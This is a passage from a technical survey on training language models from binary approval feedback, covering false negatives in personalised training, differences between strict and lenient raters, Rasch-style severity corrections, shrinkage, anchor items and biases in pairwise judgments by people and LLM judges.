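| Fine-tuning on the user's own text | 0.378 | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.203 | 0.510 |
| KTO | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.191 | 0.491 |
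| BCO | 0.373 | 0.315 | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.507 |
| C-BPO | 0.398 | 0.353 | 0.291 | 0.215 | 0.539 |

On all five tasks, KTO and BCO performed worse when other people's text was treated as disapproved than when it was ignored. With the correction, the same kind of text became useful. This is good evidence that false negatives do harm, though shared words are a crude measure of personal style.

The performance of KTO and BCO suffered most when the other texts resembled the user's own. The best value of $\alpha$ was higher for these similar texts and lower for very different ones. One would expect this pattern if the correction removes shared features.

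To set $\alpha$ before training, C-BPO fits a classifier to tell the user's texts from other people's. It then divides the classifier's average score on other people's texts by its average score on held-out texts from the user. Where the researchers checked this estimate, it was close to the best value they found by trial.

The same method would be risky for hearts or thumbs because it assumes that every labelled example is certainly positive. In the running example, it would divide the average reaction rate over all answers by the average over answers that received a heart. Even if every approving user were equally likely to react, this would give an approval rate of 80% instead of 62%. That is above the 69% limit, so the uncorrected objective would have no minimum. The estimate is too high because users disagree about B and C, and a heart from one user does not mean that the next would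 approve.

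## Strict and lenient raters

Two users who agree about how good an answer is may still label it differently, because one of them demands more before approving. When each user instead compares two answers, that difference cancels out. If leniency were the only thing separating the two kinds of judgment, comparisons would match scores adjusted for each rater's leniency. Studies that collected both kinds on the same answers found that they differ by more than leniency would explain.

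### The same answers, scored and compared

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected judgments on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Thirteen crowd workers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and either chose one or called them equal. The researchers combined the judgments of three people per item, converted the scores into preferences and checked these against the direct comparisons. They repeated this with GPT-3.5 as the judge on 42,000 pairs.

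| Scores against comparisons | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie by one method, a winner by the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The two methods disagreed on almost 60% of pairs. Bansal and colleagues conclude that people weigh different qualities depending on which method they use. In one case, raters who compared two answers preferred the denser one, while raters who scored that answer alone marked it down for being dense.

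Bansal and colleagues also infer that an evaluation favours models trained on the same kind of feedback. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a reference model's answers, the win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with the score-trained model and 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the score-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one. The human comparisons support the inference, but a difference of 0.7 points on 553 instructions is too small to show that scoring favours the score-trained model.

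The figure of 60% also overstates the conflict. Most of the disagreements involve a tie, and people disagree even when they do the same task. Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side called a tie, and found that a fourth person's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time. By the same measure, the scores in the table, which combine three people's ratings, match the comparisons about as often, 63.1% of the time. Combining three people's ratings should reduce noise, so scoring probably loses something, but much less than 60% suggests.

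In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), the same three professional translators judged each translation both alone and next to another. Scores from translations judged alone agreed with direct rankings on only 57% of Chinese–English pairs and 54% of English–German pairs. The researchers had deliberately paired systems of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely.

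Their data also show that one person's standard can shift between answers. When two translations contained the same error, translators who saw them separately marked the same words in both 27% of the time for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. Seeing the two side by side raised these figures to 68% and 79%. All the methods still ranked the Chinese–English systems the same way, because inconsistencies on single texts largely average out over a whole test set.

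### A line on the quality scale

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates people's ability to distinguish two kinds of item from their readiness to say yes. *The Application of Signal Detection Theory to Acceptability Judgments* gives a toy example in which participants accept 20 of 25 well-formed sentences and 10 of 25 ill-formed ones. If judgment errors follow a normal distribution, the two kinds of sentence are 1.095 standard deviations apart. Stricter participants with the same ability, but a threshold for accepting a sentence that is one standard deviation higher, would accept about 11 of the well-formed sentences and 3 of the ill-formed ones.

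The logistic model of thumbs, $\sigma(r-c)$, has the same form, with the rater's cut-off as the line. Suppose answer A has quality 1 and goes to a strict rater with a cut-off of 2, while answer B has quality 0 and goes to a lenient rater with a cut-off of −1. Then

$$P(\text{A approved}) = \sigma(1-2) = 0.27, \qquad P(\text{B approved}) = \sigma(0+1) = 0.73.$$

If only one of the two answers gets a thumbs-up, it is B, the worse answer, 88% of the time. But if either rater compared the two directly, they would prefer A with probability $\sigma(1-0)$, or 73%.

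### When leniency averages out

If each answer is equally likely to go to either rater, A's approval probability is the average of 27% and 88%, or 57%, and B's is the average of 12% and 73%, or 43%. A still ranks correctly above B. The conditioned policy needs no further correction, because its target is then approval by a randomly chosen rater. But the difference in log-odds is only 0.60, instead of the 1 found for each rater separately, so a method that infers quality from log-odds will underestimate how much better A is.

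Nie and colleagues found that random disagreement between annotators did little harm in training. Three annotators judged each pair of chatbot answers. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen verdict per pair reached 71.0% accuracy on a test set where all three agreed, while a model trained only on unanimous verdicts reached 70.9%. Leniency cancels out within each comparison, but differences in leniency also average out across thumbs ratings if they are unrelated to the answers.

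Averaging can take many raters, though. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies users who make no random errors and approve exactly the items above their own cut-offs. If cut-offs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an item's score equals the share of users who approve it. Only users whose cut-offs fall between two items' scores label them differently, so 98% of users give the same label to items with scores of 0.60 and 0.62. Villemaud and colleagues prove that a nearly perfect ranking of $n$ items takes a number of users proportional to $n^2$, whereas sorting by comparisons takes on the order of $n \log n$ comparisons. Ignoring constant factors, ranking 100 items would take roughly 10,000 users or several hundred comparisons.

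In their model, it helps that raters have different cut-offs. If everyone used the same one, the labels could only divide the items into two groups. Random error lessens this problem, because even a single rater then approves the better of two items slightly more often.

### When it does not

Chatbot users choose their own prompts rather than receiving them at random. Suppose the strict rater asks only programming questions and the lenient rater only chats. Answers of quality 1 then get a thumbs-up 27% of the time on programming and 88% of the time in chat, no matter how many labels are collected. A prompt-level term such as PIPA's can account for this difference, because the strict rater judges all the answers to a given programming question. BCO's single shift and RDRO's single approval rate cannot, so both methods treat the strict rater's questions as if they were hard.

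A prompt-level term doesn't help if leniency differs between answers to the same prompt. This would happen if, say, a company offered a better model to its most demanding customers. The better answers would then go to the stricter raters, as in the example with A and B.

Raters can also become stricter over time without changing which model they prefer. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, call a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that stayed the same throughout. "Both are bad" votes made up 17.1% of the total, and their share for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed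 no trend.

The rise also appeared within individual voters, at 1.90 points a month, so changes in who voted don't explain it. People who joined later were stricter from their first recorded vote. The rise remained after Chen and colleagues controlled for prompt language, content and difficulty. In their threshold model, a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches the voter's threshold. That threshold may have risen, or voters may have become better at noticing flaws. Both explanations fit the votes, and either change lowers the chance of a thumbs-up for the same answer.

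Meanwhile, the models on the site improved. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes only rose from 19.4% to 20.6%. If thumbs ratings followed the same pattern, a log that pooled both periods would show similar approval rates for old and new answers. A model trained on it would learn almost nothing about the improvement, even though people who saw both answers would usually prefer the new one.

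### Choosing where a thumbs-up begins

Researchers often make approval labels by choosing a cutoff on a numerical scale. Jung and colleagues, for example, required a score of 5 on UltraFeedback but accepted a 4 on HelpSteer2. In the data from Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of scores were above 4, so requiring a score of at least 5 would approve most answers. Requiring a 7 would approve fewer than 5% of the answers that GPT-3.5 scored, but a large proportion of those that people scored. The same score can therefore mean different levels of quality from different raters.

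The running example with answers A, B and C shows the effect of changing a rater's cut-off. The original rater's cut-off is set to 0, which is the quality of B.

| Cut-off | Approval rate | Conditioned policy (A, B, C) | KTO with equal weights pushes up | A and B get different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.20 | 86% | 0.57, 0.31, 0.12 | A and B | 11% |
| 0 | 62% | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 | A | 50% |
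| 2.20 | 28% | 0.89, 0.11, 0.01 | None | 50% |
| 4.39 | 5% | 0.93, 0.07, 0.005 | None | 11% |

A stricter threshold for a thumbs-up makes the conditioned policy more selective. The odds-tilted policy's probabilities are 0.93, 0.06 and 0.005 at every threshold, provided that the method adjusts its intercept. With equal weights, KTO stops raising the probability of even the best answer once the threshold is high enough, but balancing the weights fixes this.

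The last column matters for every method. When the line is far above or far below both answers, they usually get the same label, so it takes many more labels to tell them apart. A developer who wants to distinguish good answers from excellent ones should put the line between them and raise it as the model improves.

Another option is to keep all the grades. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does this for graded comparisons by learning the thresholds between grades from the data instead of fixing them by hand. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but shared thresholds still don't account for differences between strict and lenient raters.

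### An intercept for each rater

The most direct remedy is to estimate each rater's leniency. Many-facet Rasch models, which come from educational testing, do this by adding a severity term. In the version that *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to ratings of summaries,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{grade } k+1)}{P(\text{grade } k)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_k,$$

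where $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ the difficulty of scoring well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_k$ the threshold between two grades. With only two grades and one criterion, the rater's cut-off is $\rho_r + \tau$, up to a constant. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted such models to hate-speech annotations from nine language models and found that the models differed systematically from people in severity. Mixing human and machine labels can therefore introduce two different cut-offs.

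A simpler version rescales each rater's scores to a common average and spread, as Song and colleagues did with their translators. This assumes all raters see answers of similar quality. If the strict rater saw only A and the lenient rater only B, subtracting each rater's average would make the two answers look equal.

Raters with few labels cause another problem, because an intercept fitted to two or three thumbs is mostly noise. The usual solution, shrinkage, moves each estimate towards the average of all raters. The weight on the rater's own data is

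$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V},$$

where $\tau^2$ is now the variance of true cut-offs between raters and $V$ is the sampling variance of the rater's own estimate. If cut-offs have a variance of 1 and a rater approves about half of what they see, $V$ is roughly $4/n$ after $n$ labels. The weight is then 20% after one label, 50% after four and 90% after 36.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage to the scores of 1,394 people in PRISM, a dataset in which participants from many countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The method leaves the reward model unchanged and learns an offset and a slope for each person to convert the model's output into that person's scores. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one conversion for everybody, 23.7 with a separate unshrunk fit for each person and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of this gain came from the offsets, and it appeared even when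 Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs, so knowing how generous someone is helps to predict their scores whatever they are rating.

The correction doesn't improve the reward model's accuracy in identifying the preferred answer, which was 68.3% with or without it. This is unavoidable, because an offset and a positive slope cannot change the order in which a person ranks answers. Raj also reports a reinforcement-learning test in which training against the uncorrected reward collapsed as the model drifted from its starting point, while training against the corrected reward did not. A constant offset cancels in the penalised objective, so the benefit probably came from the slopes, which act like a change in the penalty on drift.

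PEBS corrects a reward model that Raj had already trained on comparisons. A reward model trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback would need the rater intercepts during training, because it could otherwise learn raters' leniency as part of the reward. It would also need stable user identities, and demographic information is a poor substitute. Of the six personal characteristics Raj tested, only gender was significantly related to the fitted corrections, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

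### Shared raters, anchors and a few pairs

If one rater labels two answers to the same prompt, the cut-off cancels by the Rasch argument, and no one has to estimate it. However, this method discards pairs in which both answers get the same label. With A and B, that happens 68% of the time for the strict rater and 68% of the time for the lenient one. Ordinary logs also contain few cases where one user labels two answers to the same prompt, and these come mainly from users who asked for a second answer, often because they disliked the first. The method also assumes that the cut-off stays the same between the two labels, which the translators' inconsistent error marks give reason to doubt.

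Anchors are answers that many raters label. Suppose both raters label a set of anchors of quality 0. The lenient rater approves 73% of them and the strict one 12%, a difference of 3 in log-odds, which equals the difference between their cut-offs. Adding 3 to the log-odds of A's approval under the strict rater raises it from 27% to 88%, so A ranks above B. But with 25 anchor labels from each rater, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.8, so anchors work better for groups of raters or periods of time than for individual users.

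Chen and colleagues tested anchors on the drift in standards. For each unchanged model, they used votes on other models to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted this from the model's own trend. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. It worked because the drift was common to nearly all the models. Anchors would work less well if users became stricter about code but not about poetry, unless there were anchors for both.

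The remaining option is to collect some comparisons along with the thumbs. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) propose SCoRa, a model that treats a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary item whose quality equals the cut-off, which the model learns. Comparisons determine the differences in quality between items, and ratings show where the items lie relative to the cut-off. They found that a mixture beat either kind of feedback alone on the same budget when the order of the best items mattered most. In that setting, ratings identify the promising items, and comparisons, which each use more of the budget, go to those.

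The experiments used synthetic data. SCoRa uses the same cut-off for all raters, though one could add a separate cut-off for each. The assumption that ratings and comparisons measure the same quality is harder to defend. If people value density when they compare answers but not when they score them, as in the case from *Peering Through Preferences*, no choice of cut-off will reconcile the two kinds of data.

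### Biases in comparisons

Comparisons can have a cut-off too. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* notes that single judgments are subject to criterion bias and forced choices are subject to position bias. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* points out that a forced choice is criterion-free only if the observer favours neither position. Suppose an unbiased rater would choose answer A 73% of the time, but the actual rater favours whichever answer comes first by 0.5 in log-odds. A then wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. Random ordering gives an average of 72%, close to the unbiased rate, so this bias is easy to control.

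The order of the answers can still have a large effect. Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to compare each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever its choice changed, which happened in 47% of pairs.

A preference for irrelevant features is more troublesome because it persists whichever position the answer is in. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had language models judge pairs of answers, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The verdict flipped in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of the time when the models scored each answer separately. In another test, where both answers followed all the formatting instructions, the judges gave them identical scores at least 85% of the time but declared a tie in fewer than 8% of comparisons. Separate scores may be more stable partly because the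 scale is coarse, which can also hide real differences.

Other evidence favours direct comparisons over separate scores. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two language-model judges agreed on 88% of direct comparisons and on 75% of preferences derived from separate scores. The comparisons also matched the majority of human rankings more often, at 73% against 63–69% for the derived preferences. The match with people is the better evidence, because agreement between two judges could reflect a shared bias.

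People are not very consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants who repeated a comparison chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. The figure was 74% if they had first called one answer much better, and 59% if slightly better. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model and picks the better answer 80% of the time would also repeat a choice 68% of the time. The changed choices may therefore be ordinary noise, which more comparisons would average out.

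*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that when answers are complex and of high quality, even qualified human evaluators often contradict themselves or prefer answers in a circle (A over B, B over C and C over A). Noise can explain some of this. If a rater compares three equally good answers in pairs and picks at random, the choices form a circle a quarter of the time. More circles than noise predicts would mean that the rater has no single quality scale on which to set a cut-off.
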